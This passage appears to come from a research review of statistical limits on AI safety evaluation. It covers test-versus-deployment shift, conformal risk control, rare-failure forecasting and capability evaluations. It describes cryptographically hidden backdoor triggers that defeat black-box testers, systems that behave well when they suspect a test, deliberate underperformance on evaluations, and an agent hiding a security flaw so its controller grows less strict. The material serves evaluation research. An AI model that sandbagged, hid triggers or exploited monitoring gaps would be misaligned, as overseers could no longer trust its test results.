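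Neither assumption is always the weaker one. A tenfold limit on the ratio allows a total variation distance of up to 90 percentage points, which would make the distance bound useless. But a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a system's refusals) invented after the test had no chance of appearing in it, so no finite ratio limit c covers it. If such prompts make up 1% of traffic, they add at most one percentage point to the distance bound. A company can also combine the two assumptions by treating a small share of traffic as if it always fails and applying the ratio limit to the rest. Doing this with a 1% share and c = 10 gives a bound of 6.7%.

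An assumed bound on the total variation distance between the test and deployment prompt distributions is hard to justify. If a classifier flags 60% of deployment prompts and 10% of test prompts, the distance is at least about 50 percentage points. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that the distance is small. Most free-text prompts are unique, so two samples with no prompt in common could come from identical distributions or from distributions that never overlap. Comparing samples can therefore reveal that an assumed bound is too low, but it can also miss a large error.

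A tester who has a log of real traffic can design the test so that no logged prompt is more than ten times as likely in the log as in the test. To do this, the tester divides the log into categories, gives each category at least a tenth of its real share in the test, and draws prompts at random within each category. The remaining assumption is that future traffic will resemble the log.

### How far two benchmarks are from real queries

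Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar public set of 400 harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur represented each prompt numerically in two ways, with word frequencies and with a small neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together. With both methods, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 to 0.19) as to the real queries (about 0.06). On two other distance measures, the benchmarks also differed from the real queries, but they differed about as much from each other.

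These distances compare numerical summaries of text. They are not total variation distances or limits on c, so they can't be used in either bound. They do show that a company shouldn't assume its benchmark resembles ordinary traffic, which is unsurprising when the benchmark is a list of harmful requests. The difference may even be reassuring, since ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, probably give a system fewer chances to do harm. But this is an assumption about the system's behaviour that the distances don't test.

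They also don't cover attack traffic. Kaur's sample represents ordinary use, while deployment also includes attempts at misuse and deliberate attacks, some written in code or other languages or framed as role-play. An adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary queries and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Such a collection would still contain only past attacks, and attackers change their methods.

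### Estimating harm behind a hidden trigger

A company might settle for an estimate of the deployment harm rate instead of a guaranteed limit. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines how accurate such an estimate can be when a tester sees only inputs and outputs. It considers systems that behave safely except on certain "trigger" inputs. Triggers have a probability of at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment. L is the gap in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

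A trigger can occur without an attacker planting it. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car's test data contain little snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region.

Suppose the tester draws m random inputs from the test distribution. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses to estimate deployment harm, there is a system in the class for which the expected error is at least

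(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, the test contains no triggers. The tester then sees the same results from both systems and has to give both the same estimate. Their true harm rates differ by at least δL, so the two errors add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2. (Srivastava's proof takes a less direct route that loses another factor of two.)

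Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test prompts and 20% of deployment prompts, with L = 1. After 520 tests, the expected error is at least 0.05 × 0.949, or 4.7 percentage points. The minimum falls to 1.8 points after 10,000 tests and to almost zero after 100,000, because by then the tester has almost certainly seen a trigger. If the test distribution contains no triggers, the minimum stays at five points no matter how long testing continues.

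A tester who chooses each prompt in light of earlier answers might do better. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random. A hash function assigns every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. Whatever the tester tries next has probability ε of being a trigger, so m attempts find one with probability at most mε. The minimum error is

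(εL/4)(1 − mε).

In the example, this is 0.0024 percentage points, about 2,000 times smaller than before. The formula contains ε instead of δ because, as Srivastava acknowledges, triggers scattered at random are on average just as rare in deployment as in the test. The result confirms that rare failures take many attempts to find, but it does not show that a tester who can choose prompts will miss a trigger that is common in use. Someone who suspects that snow is a problem can test the car in snow.

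Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in deployment but hidden even from this tester. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the system misbehaves when f(π) = x, which almost never holds for a random pair. Whoever controls the deployment environment has the key, so they can find a matching π for any x and make every input a trigger. A tester with realistic computing power and no key can do no better than guess whether the system is safe.

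This argument assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester cannot compute f, since a tester who could would be able to make a trigger by picking any π and computing x = f(π). The argument depends mostly on this second assumption. If the tester sees only inputs and outputs, a random 128-bit password would hide the trigger just as well without any cryptographic assumption, because a million guesses would have less than one chance in 10³² of finding it. Cryptography could help hide triggers from a tester who reads the system's code, but in Srivastava's construction that tester could find f in the code and use it to make triggers.

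### From a class of systems to one system

These theorems show that for every testing method they cover, some system in the class defeats it. A company therefore can't claim that its black-box tests would expose every possible hidden trigger. The theorems don't show that any particular system has such a trigger. Srivastava says that the constructions are worst cases and don't imply that typical trained systems behave this way.

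The unsafe system also has to match the safe one exactly on every input outside the trigger set. A real system that behaves unsafely on some inputs might show signs of this on others, where testers could detect them. Capability evaluations can help measure how often real systems can tell a test from ordinary use.

Srivastava contrasts these limits with the prospects for a "white-box" tester, who can look inside the system. This tester has a probe, a detector that reads the system's internal state and guesses whether an input is a trigger. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. To estimate deployment harm within a tolerance t, with a chance of at most η of missing it, Srivastava gives as sufficient

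(18/(γ²t²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment, and the same number from the test distribution.

The black-box testers had no deployment samples, which seems to explain the entire white-box advantage. With a perfect probe, a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula shows that about 987,000 samples of each kind are enough. A black-box tester with deployment samples could grade the outputs and take the average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Srivastava also uses, shows that about 18,400 samples would then be enough. Fewer samples might suffice in either case, so the comparison doesn't prove that probes are inefficient, but it does mean that the theorem shows no benefit from white-box access beyond what deployment data already provide.

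A probe could in principle save grading work, because it can count triggers among deployment inputs without anyone judging the outputs. The tester would still need to know how harmful the outputs on triggers are. Srivastava estimates this from test samples, and the proof treats all of them as informative about that harm, although only a small fraction ε are triggers. Its correction for probe errors also fails when triggers are rare. If the probe is right 80% of the time on both triggers and other inputs, 1% of inputs are triggers, and every trigger causes the maximum harm of 1, the corrected estimate of that harm is about 0.05.

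### Calibrating how cautious a system should be

With labelled cases from the right population, a company can do more than measure a failure rate. It can tune a safeguard to keep the rate below a target. Conformal risk control is a general method for this, and Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use it to flag unsupported sentences in AI-written medical summaries so that a clinician can check them. The procedure has five steps:

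1. Collect n summaries and label each sentence as supported or unsupported by the source document.
2. Have another AI system give every sentence a support score between 0 and 1.
3. For each possible threshold λ, flag the sentences that score λ or lower. A summary counts as a failure if it contains an unsupported sentence without a flag.
4. Let R(λ) be the share of the n summaries that fail. Choose the smallest λ for which (n/(n + 1)) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) is at most the target α.
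5. Use that λ on new summaries.

With 350 summaries and a target of 15%, the chosen threshold must leave no more than 51 failures. The extra 1/(n + 1) comes from assuming that the next summary fails.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the labelled cases and the next case could be reordered without changing their joint probability. If we knew the labels of all 351 summaries, we could choose a threshold that lets at most 15% of them fail. Under exchangeability, the new summary is equally likely to be any of the 351, so its chance of failing would be at most 15%. In practice, the new summary's label is unknown, so the method assumes it fails, which can only make the threshold stricter. The guarantee also requires that raising the threshold never causes new failures, which holds because raising it only adds flags.

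The failure rate stays under the target whatever the quality of the support scores, but poor scores lead to more flags and more work for clinicians.

Bedi and colleagues tried this on five kinds of document with a 15% target. Between 5.7% and 12.8% of held-out summaries failed, and the tool flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences. They split the documents at random, which guaranteed that the calibration and test documents were exchangeable. The results therefore confirm that the procedure works under that condition, but not that it would still work on next year's documents. The labels came from an AI system, so the guarantee applies to errors as that system defines them. On 46 documents labelled by clinicians, the tool flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported.

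### An average that can hide a group

The 15% is an average over summaries. If 18% of summaries are long and fail 60% of the time, while the rest fail 5% of the time, the overall rate is still just under 15%. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular patient's summary, or long summaries as a group.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the company might have drawn, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. To catch important omissions from summaries, Bedi and colleagues use a stricter method that keeps the average risk within the target for at least 95% of calibration sets. This method requires at least 19 documents, the smallest number for which a 15% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of producing no failures.

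A change in the mix of cases can also break the overall guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for when small AI systems should decline to answer science questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among the questions answered. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of 500 resamples, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. Its average error rate was 9.9%, so many of the overruns were small. Using the system's own confidence to define difficulty inflated the effect. When difficulty was based on another AI system's confidence, the error rate exceeded 10% in 31% of resamples.

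Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty eliminated the overruns for two of the three systems. A guarantee that covers every group at once leaves more questions unanswered. Under the full method of Salem and colleagues, Qwen3-4B answered 48% of questions, down from 85% with a single threshold. The company also has to name the groups in advance and have enough labelled cases in each, so the guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody thought of.

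The developer can also cause the shift. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but kept the old threshold, the error rate among answered questions rose to 20%, twice the target. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then answered 36% of questions instead of 67%. A more formal wording of the prompt made almost no difference. A company that edits its system's instructions after calibration assumes that the edit is harmless, and a few hundred new labelled examples would test this assumption.

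### When the target is out of reach

Sometimes a system makes so many errors that no threshold can help much. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how often a system must abstain if its error rate on all inputs is μ and the target among its answers is α. Suppose it answers a share p of inputs. Errors among the answers make up at most αp of all inputs, and the inputs it declines can account for at most 1 − p more, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

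share declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

A system with a 24% error rate must decline at least 15.6% of inputs to bring the error rate on the inputs it answers down to 10%. At an 84% error rate, it must decline at least 82%. A system can reach these minimums only if it would have got every declined input wrong, so a real system usually has to decline more. The inequality holds for any method and any distribution, but to apply it the company needs to know the error rate μ for the population it will serve.

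Kotte tested six AI systems on tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text. Between 51 and 80 of the 716 combinations of system, dataset, confidence score and target were certified, depending on the statistical bound. In the main run, none of the certified combinations exceeded its target on held-out data from the same dataset.

Kotte then calibrated on one dataset and applied the threshold to another, for example moving from news articles to social media posts. In 14 of the 16 transfers, the error rate among the answers was at least 19%, exceeding the 10% target. In the two that met the target, the system answered almost nothing.

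This was a severe test because error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so any valid method would have had to decline at least a third of inputs. But milder shifts also caused failures. When Kotte split datasets by entry order, which for the news articles was publication date, 15 of 25 thresholds exceeded their targets.

Kotte also built a monitor that receives the correct result for every input, including those it declines. For each possible threshold, it keeps a running upper bound on the error rate that stays valid under continuous checking. It releases an answer only when the answer's score clears a threshold whose bound is below the target. On the same 16 transfers, it never exceeded the target. A monitor can achieve that by releasing very few answers, and the minimum abstention rate required this one to withhold answers on at least a third of inputs. Kotte also reports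 release rates of 65% to 97%, but these come from other data, where the target was achievable.

Kotte describes the monitor as controlling the error rate of released answers under any shift, but the proof only bounds the average error rate over all past inputs that clear a threshold, including inputs whose answers the monitor held back. If the inputs change after the monitor has observed 1,000 correct answers, it can release several wrong ones before its bound reflects the change.

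Kotte proves that if a method learns whether an answer is correct only after releasing it, the method can't guarantee its error rate under arbitrary shift, because an adversary can make the first released answer wrong. But a monitor with full feedback also has to decide whether to release each answer before learning if it is correct, so the same adversary would rule out a guarantee for the monitor too.

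### Adjusting after every outcome

Online methods give up on predicting the next case and correct themselves as results arrive. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use one called conformal decision theory to control AI agents. A number λ sets how cautious the agent is. After each decision, the agent's controller observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates

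λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − α),

where η is the step size. A harmful outcome makes the agent more cautious and a harmless one makes it slightly less so. With α = 5%, one failure raises λ by as much as 19 harmless decisions lower it.

Adding up the updates over T decisions shows why this works:

average loss = α + (λ_final − λ_start)/(ηT).

If failures stop once λ reaches some safe level, λ can't climb much beyond that level, and the last term shrinks as T grows. Suppose λ starts at 0, the safe level is 1 and η is 0.05. The average loss is then at most about 5% + 21/T, or 7.1% after 1,000 decisions. This bound requires no assumption about the inputs, which could shift constantly or come from an adversary.

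However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. If λ has no lower limit, it falls to −25 after the agent makes 10,000 harmless decisions in a row. An adversary could then cause about 550 failures in a row before λ reached the safe level, and the average loss would still be only 5.2%. A lower limit of 0 on λ would shorten this run to 22 failures without weakening the guarantee on the average.

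If declining counts as zero loss, the average loss understates how often the system's answers are wrong. A system that declines 90% of inputs can get every answer it gives wrong and still meet a 10% target for average loss.

Kotte also tried an online method on the 16 dataset transfers, and it too missed the target on 14. This is poor evidence against online methods in general, because the paper's update rule has the wrong sign. It lowers the threshold after errors, which makes the system answer more often. On one transfer to social media posts, the system answered 99% of inputs with an error rate of 53%.

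The guarantee that Overman and Bayati use also requires a reliably safe fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person, and a controller that can observe the losses. If an agent hides a security flaw in a program and nobody notices, the controller records the decision as harmless and becomes less strict. Even with perfect feedback, the controller keeps becoming less strict until something goes wrong. That may be acceptable for rude replies or failed refunds, but not for harms that must never happen.

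## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If a model has no failures on 3,000 random prompts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that scale, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 2.5 million failures a day, and a rate of one in a million would still mean 2,500. Lowering the 95% upper bound to one in a million takes about three million prompts without a failure.

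A test with a few thousand prompts will almost always show no failures, whether the true failure rate is one in ten million or one in a trillion. Any estimate that low therefore relies on something besides the number of failures observed. Usually this is an assumption about the tail, the small share of queries or answers where the danger is greatest.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A query that draws a refusal almost every time may still get a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. A query with p = 10⁻³ and one with p = 10⁻¹² will both usually pass a test. The method uses the difference between them to forecast the most dangerous query that the system will meet in use:

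1. Draw a few hundred or a thousand queries at random from the population expected in deployment, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of test queries that scored at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.
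5. Convert the score at that point back to a probability.

The straight line is the modelling assumption, and it comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose tail is close to a straight line on this plot, by analogy with the regular way AI systems' errors shrink as training continues.

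The theory doesn't guarantee that the line stays straight. The maximums of normally distributed scores also approach the Gumbel family, yet the tail of a normal distribution curves on this plot. Any short stretch looks straight, but the slope keeps changing further out.

As an invented example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries suggests that one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻¹² and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁹. A straight line and a normal curve can both pass through these two points. Between the points, their values of p differ by less than 25%, which is far too little to notice with ten data points. Further out they separate:

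| Number of queries | Highest p, straight line | Highest p, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million | 0.016% | 0.0015% |
| 1 billion | 2.5% | 0.1% |

At a million times the sample size, the forecasts differ by a factor of about 25. Forecasts of how often dangerous queries arrive differ far more. If the system receives a billion queries a day, the straight line predicts about six queries a day with at least a 1% chance of a harmful answer, while the normal curve predicts one such query every four years.

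Even if a straight line is the right model, a slope estimated from ten points is uncertain by about a third. In this example, an error of that size in either direction would change the forecast for a billion queries to 0.14% or 13%.

Neither curve accounts for a kind of query that the test didn't include. If one query in a million contained a jailbreak that always worked, a test of 1,000 queries would miss it 99.9% of the time, but a billion queries would include about 1,000 such jailbreaks.

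### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They had an AI system write 100,000 queries for each topic. In most experiments, p was the probability that the tested system would respond with one particular sentence containing the information, because an AI system can calculate that in a single pass. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

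The straight-line forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. Another method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The straight-line forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

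On these data, the straight line was much better than the normal curve at forecasting how often p would exceed a chosen level. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the normal curve. Jones and colleagues report that both methods got worse at forecasting the highest p as the number of queries grew, but that the straight line worsened more gradually.

In a smaller experiment with a more realistic measure, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chatbot, and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. When no test query had a p above 50% but a later query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

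None of these tests went beyond three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would take billions of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance tested, though Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to that scale with only slightly more extrapolation on the plot. The test and "deployment" queries also came from the same generator, so the results don't show what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. The forecasts had no error margins.

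### Estimating from inside the network

A different approach tries to calculate the probability of a failure from the network's internal structure. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes this approach in response to the weaknesses of adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers search for inputs that cause a catastrophe and then train the AI system to handle them safely. Testers can miss rare inputs, and users may later search harder than the testers did. An AI system that intended harm might also behave well whenever it suspected a test.

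Such a system would probably misjudge its situation occasionally. If it did so once in a trillion inputs, a search would be unlikely to catch it, but a good enough estimate of its failure rate might still distinguish it from a harmless system.

In the centre's example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and they are all independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. If the same cause always switches on all 20 together, the probability is 1%. The individual rates are the same in both cases, but the probabilities differ by 38 orders of magnitude.

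The simplest of the proposed estimators models each layer's activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer, as a multivariate normal distribution. It uses the averages and correlations at one layer to approximate those at the next. It repeats this through the network, then estimates the probability of a catastrophic output without having to find an input that causes one.

The centre itself calls this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed. For example, suppose the first layer calculates a scrambled yes-or-no value from the input, and the second layer recalculates it and compares the two. The values always match, but an estimator that can't follow the scrambling treats them as independent coin flips and gives a match a probability of 50%. A later post, *Competing with sampling*, describes the aim as an algorithm that can use a full explanation of a network's structure, even one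 that no human could understand.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early methods for estimating how often a random input would make a language model choose a particular word fragment next. They used small models with one, two or four layers. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

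One method split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined the parts in every possible pairing. This can turn 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which seeks out inputs that cause the rare output.

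Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that nobody would have those probabilities in practice and retested the methods without the adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero. The recombination method gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

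Parulekar and Liu also built a method that fits an explicit heavy-tailed distribution to the activations. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. It generally scored best when errors in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate.

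The centre has since obtained better results on an easier problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights and random inputs. Its method tracks averages, correlations and higher-order relationships between activations, without running the network on any inputs. Using as much computing power as about 5,700 samples would need, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event. In a separate test of average outputs, the most elaborate versions of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers, although the theory predicts that they would do better again on wider ones.

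The researchers drew these networks' weights at random themselves, so the approximation has mathematical support much like a random sample's. Wu and colleagues prove that, averaged over the draw of weights, the method beats sampling for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. Training removes this support because it selects weights for the behaviour they produce. The centre accepts that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate, and hopes to correct for this with information from the training process. Until that works, such an estimate for a deployed chatbot would rest on unvalidated assumptions about its activations.

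### Sampling from a more dangerous system

Importance sampling changes which outputs the tester sees and then corrects for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to the chance that one query gets a harmful answer. They alter the AI system's activations to weaken its refusals, sample k answers from the altered system, and calculate

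estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × T(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, T is the original system's probability of giving that answer, and U is the altered, unsafe system's probability of giving it. If the unsafe system gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 100,000 tries, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The answer appears about 50 times in 500 samples from the unsafe system, so the original's estimated failure rate is about (50 × 1/10,000) / 500, or one in 100,000.

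The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples, as long as the unsafe system can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the two systems. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They compared the estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which can't confirm rates far below one in 10,000. For Microsoft's Phi-4 system, the estimated rate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for one question and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for a reworded version, 300 million times higher. Even a perfect estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings.

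An unbiased estimate can also be badly wrong in almost every run. Suppose there are two harmful answers. The original system gives A once in a million tries and B once in 10,000, while the unsafe system gives A half the time and B once in a million. A run of 1,000 samples from the unsafe system will miss B 99.9% of the time, and the estimate will then be about one in a million, a hundred times too low. In the remaining runs, a single B is weighted so heavily that it raises the estimate to about 10%. The average over all runs is correct, but a tester with one run will probably get an estimate that is far too low, with a small error margin.

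Drawing half the samples from the original system prevents enormous importance weights, but 1,000 samples would still miss B about 95% of the time. Any altered system that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely, and failures among those are no easier to find than before. So although importance sampling can give an unbiased estimate far below 3/n, a guaranteed upper bound that low still requires an assumption about where the failures are.

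Liu and colleagues use the original system rather than an altered one. Their method pauses many half-written answers and groups them by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to end in harm and drops some from the others. If a group with a total weight of 1% grows to 100 copies, each copy counts for 0.01%. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because each group's total weight stays the same and the original system writes all the text.

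A surrogate, a simplified stand-in for the real system, can play a similar supporting role. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a method for testing vehicles and drones in simulation. The surrogate predicts where failures are likely, the tester runs more simulations there, and importance weights correct the failure count for the extra sampling. Part of the sample still comes from normal operating conditions in case the surrogate is wrong. As in model-assisted survey estimation, a bad surrogate then mostly makes the estimate less precise.

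The risk is greater when the tester estimates the failure probability directly from the surrogate, as the activation methods do. More computing power then brings the estimate closer to the surrogate's failure rate, which may be far from the real system's. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that their method is unbiased only if the fitted distribution is correct.

### Making a forecast testable

A company has to decide whether to release a system even without a guaranteed figure for how often its rarest failures occur. DNV argues that conditional evidence is still valuable when people can examine and challenge the conditions. Some decisions also need little precision. For example, Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two AI systems should write attack queries on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the system that won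 more often. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, they were right 79% of the time.

A company can also look for conclusions that hold under every tail it considers plausible. In the invented example, both curves predict that a billion queries will include one with a chance of about 0.1% or more of a harmful answer. If the company finds that risk unacceptable, it doesn't need to know which curve is right.

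Where the choice of curve does matter, a larger held-out sample can help. The straight line predicts that ten queries in a million will have a p above 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the normal curve predicts two. A company with a million logged queries could make both forecasts from 1,000 of them and check the forecasts against the rest. The forecast for a million queries would then be conditional and checkable. The forecast for a billion would still be an extrapolation, but by a factor of a thousand instead of a million. Angell and colleagues tested a much shorter extrapolation, using 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the risk from the other 70%. The forecast was reliable, but most of the original questions probably had rewordings in both parts, which would have made the task easier.

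A company can build a track record by publishing forecasts before release and later comparing them with failures in use. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest p during deployment and updating the forecast as queries accumulate. This works for failures that the company can recognise and survive. For a catastrophe, the first observed case would come too late, so the company would have to assume that the tail for catastrophes resembles the tail for milder failures. It can't test that assumption by forecasting rude or mistaken answers well, particularly if the AI system might cause harm deliberately. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its approach would miss a system waiting for one particular input that the testers don't know about and can't produce.

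## What capability evaluations show about presence and absence

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do when someone tries to make it succeed, for example at breaking into a protected network or guiding a beginner through laboratory work. A failure rate, by contrast, describes what the system does on some mix of inputs. Companies often use the results of capability evaluations to argue that a system lacks a dangerous ability.

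A single verified success shows that an AI system has a capability under the conditions of the test. If a system writes code that takes over a target computer, and the tester confirms it, then the system can do this with that prompt and those tools. A failure is harder to interpret. The system may lack the ability, or it may have failed on purpose. The tester may also have written a poor prompt, left out a tool or stopped too soon.

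Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from cybersecurity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On one set of hacking tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. Another team then gave the same system better scaffolding, the software that gives an AI system tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

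The first result was still accurate as a record of what happened. It helps to keep three statements apart:

- "The system failed on these tasks with this setup."
- "It would still fail if someone put in more effort."
- "It cannot cause the harm."

Good records establish the first statement outright. With enough random trials, a tester can also put an upper limit on the success rate, but only for the setup tested. The second statement depends on an assumption about elicitation, the effort to get a system to show the most it can do. More effort could prove the statement wrong, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo, but it can't rule out a better method that nobody has tried. The third could be false even if the second is true, because the system might cause the same harm in a way that doesn't involve these tasks.

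Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, express the asymmetry in a formula. They rank dangers on a single scale and estimate a system's true level, y, by the highest level that any test detects, ŷ. They assume that a system never passes a test above its true level, so the estimate can only be too low. The chance that the tests detect nothing above ŷ is

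exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from ŷ to y,

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests to dangers at level u. As an invented example, suppose the true level is 8 out of 10 and r is 0.5 throughout. The estimate is then 6 or lower 37% of the time. If none of the tests can detect anything between 6 and 8, it is 6 or lower every time. An estimate of 6 looks the same in both cases, so the tester has to learn the sensitivity from somewhere else.

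### From failed tasks to a safe system

Concluding from failed tasks that a system is safe requires at least three assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call on developers to state and defend them.

The first assumption is that testers have considered every route to serious harm. Test results can't confirm this, because they cover only the routes someone thought of, though an attack by an overlooked route would refute it. For misuse, testers need to find only the routes that human attackers could find, and they can consult people with similar expertise. If the system itself might cause the harm, they also have to find routes that the system could notice but people would miss.

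The second assumption is that a system that fails a proxy task would also fail the real task, which is too dangerous or too slow to test directly. One system that failed the proxy but managed the real task would refute this, but few testers would be willing to run the real task to check. For misuse, experts can at least identify the steps that human attackers can't skip, but an AI system acting on its own might reach the same end without the skill that the proxy measures.

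Proxy tests for the same danger can also give conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether the system could help novices with the laboratory skills behind known biological threats. Astra scored 56% on virology troubleshooting, above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, but 41% on finding errors in published protocols, below the threshold of 54%. Someone who had run only the protocol test might have concluded that Astra lacked the capability. Three of the four results exceeded their thresholds, and OpenAI chose to treat the system as having the capability.

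The third assumption is that elicitation was adequate. Testers can sometimes replace part of this assumption with an upper bound on the score. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused many of them. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Answering the refused questions could not have raised the score above that, as long as OpenAI identified all the refusals. The adjustment does not account for wrong answers that a system gives on purpose.

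A claim that elicitation was adequate is easier to defend when the concern is misuse, because the testers only have to do better than the attackers. They can work with a version that has had no safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task, while the public gets monitored access to the finished product. This advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the system's weights, the numbers that training produces. Even if the weights stay private, a government could put more resources into elicitation than the testers did. When the concern is harm by the system itself, the testers have to find the limit of what it can do, and they have no human attackers to compare themselves with. Barnett and Thiergart add that such a system could cause harm during training or internal use, before any release decision.

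Capability evaluations fundamentally cannot guarantee an upper limit on a system's abilities, but failures can still be good evidence that an ability is absent. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same effort would have revealed the ability in a system that had it.

### Forecasting the next system

Companies also test current systems to decide whether it is safe to train a more capable one. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this practice, including versions of three assumptions described above.

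| Assumption | What data can show | How far it can be justified |
|---|---|---|
| The testers have considered the next system's routes to harm | A new route can refute it, usually too late | Perhaps in future for misuse; not feasible for harm by the system |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursors | Direct tests of the precursors can check it | As for existing systems |
| The dangerous ability needs the precursors | One counterexample can refute it | Not rigorously at present |
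| Elicitation of the precursors is adequate | Better elicitation can refute it | As for existing systems |
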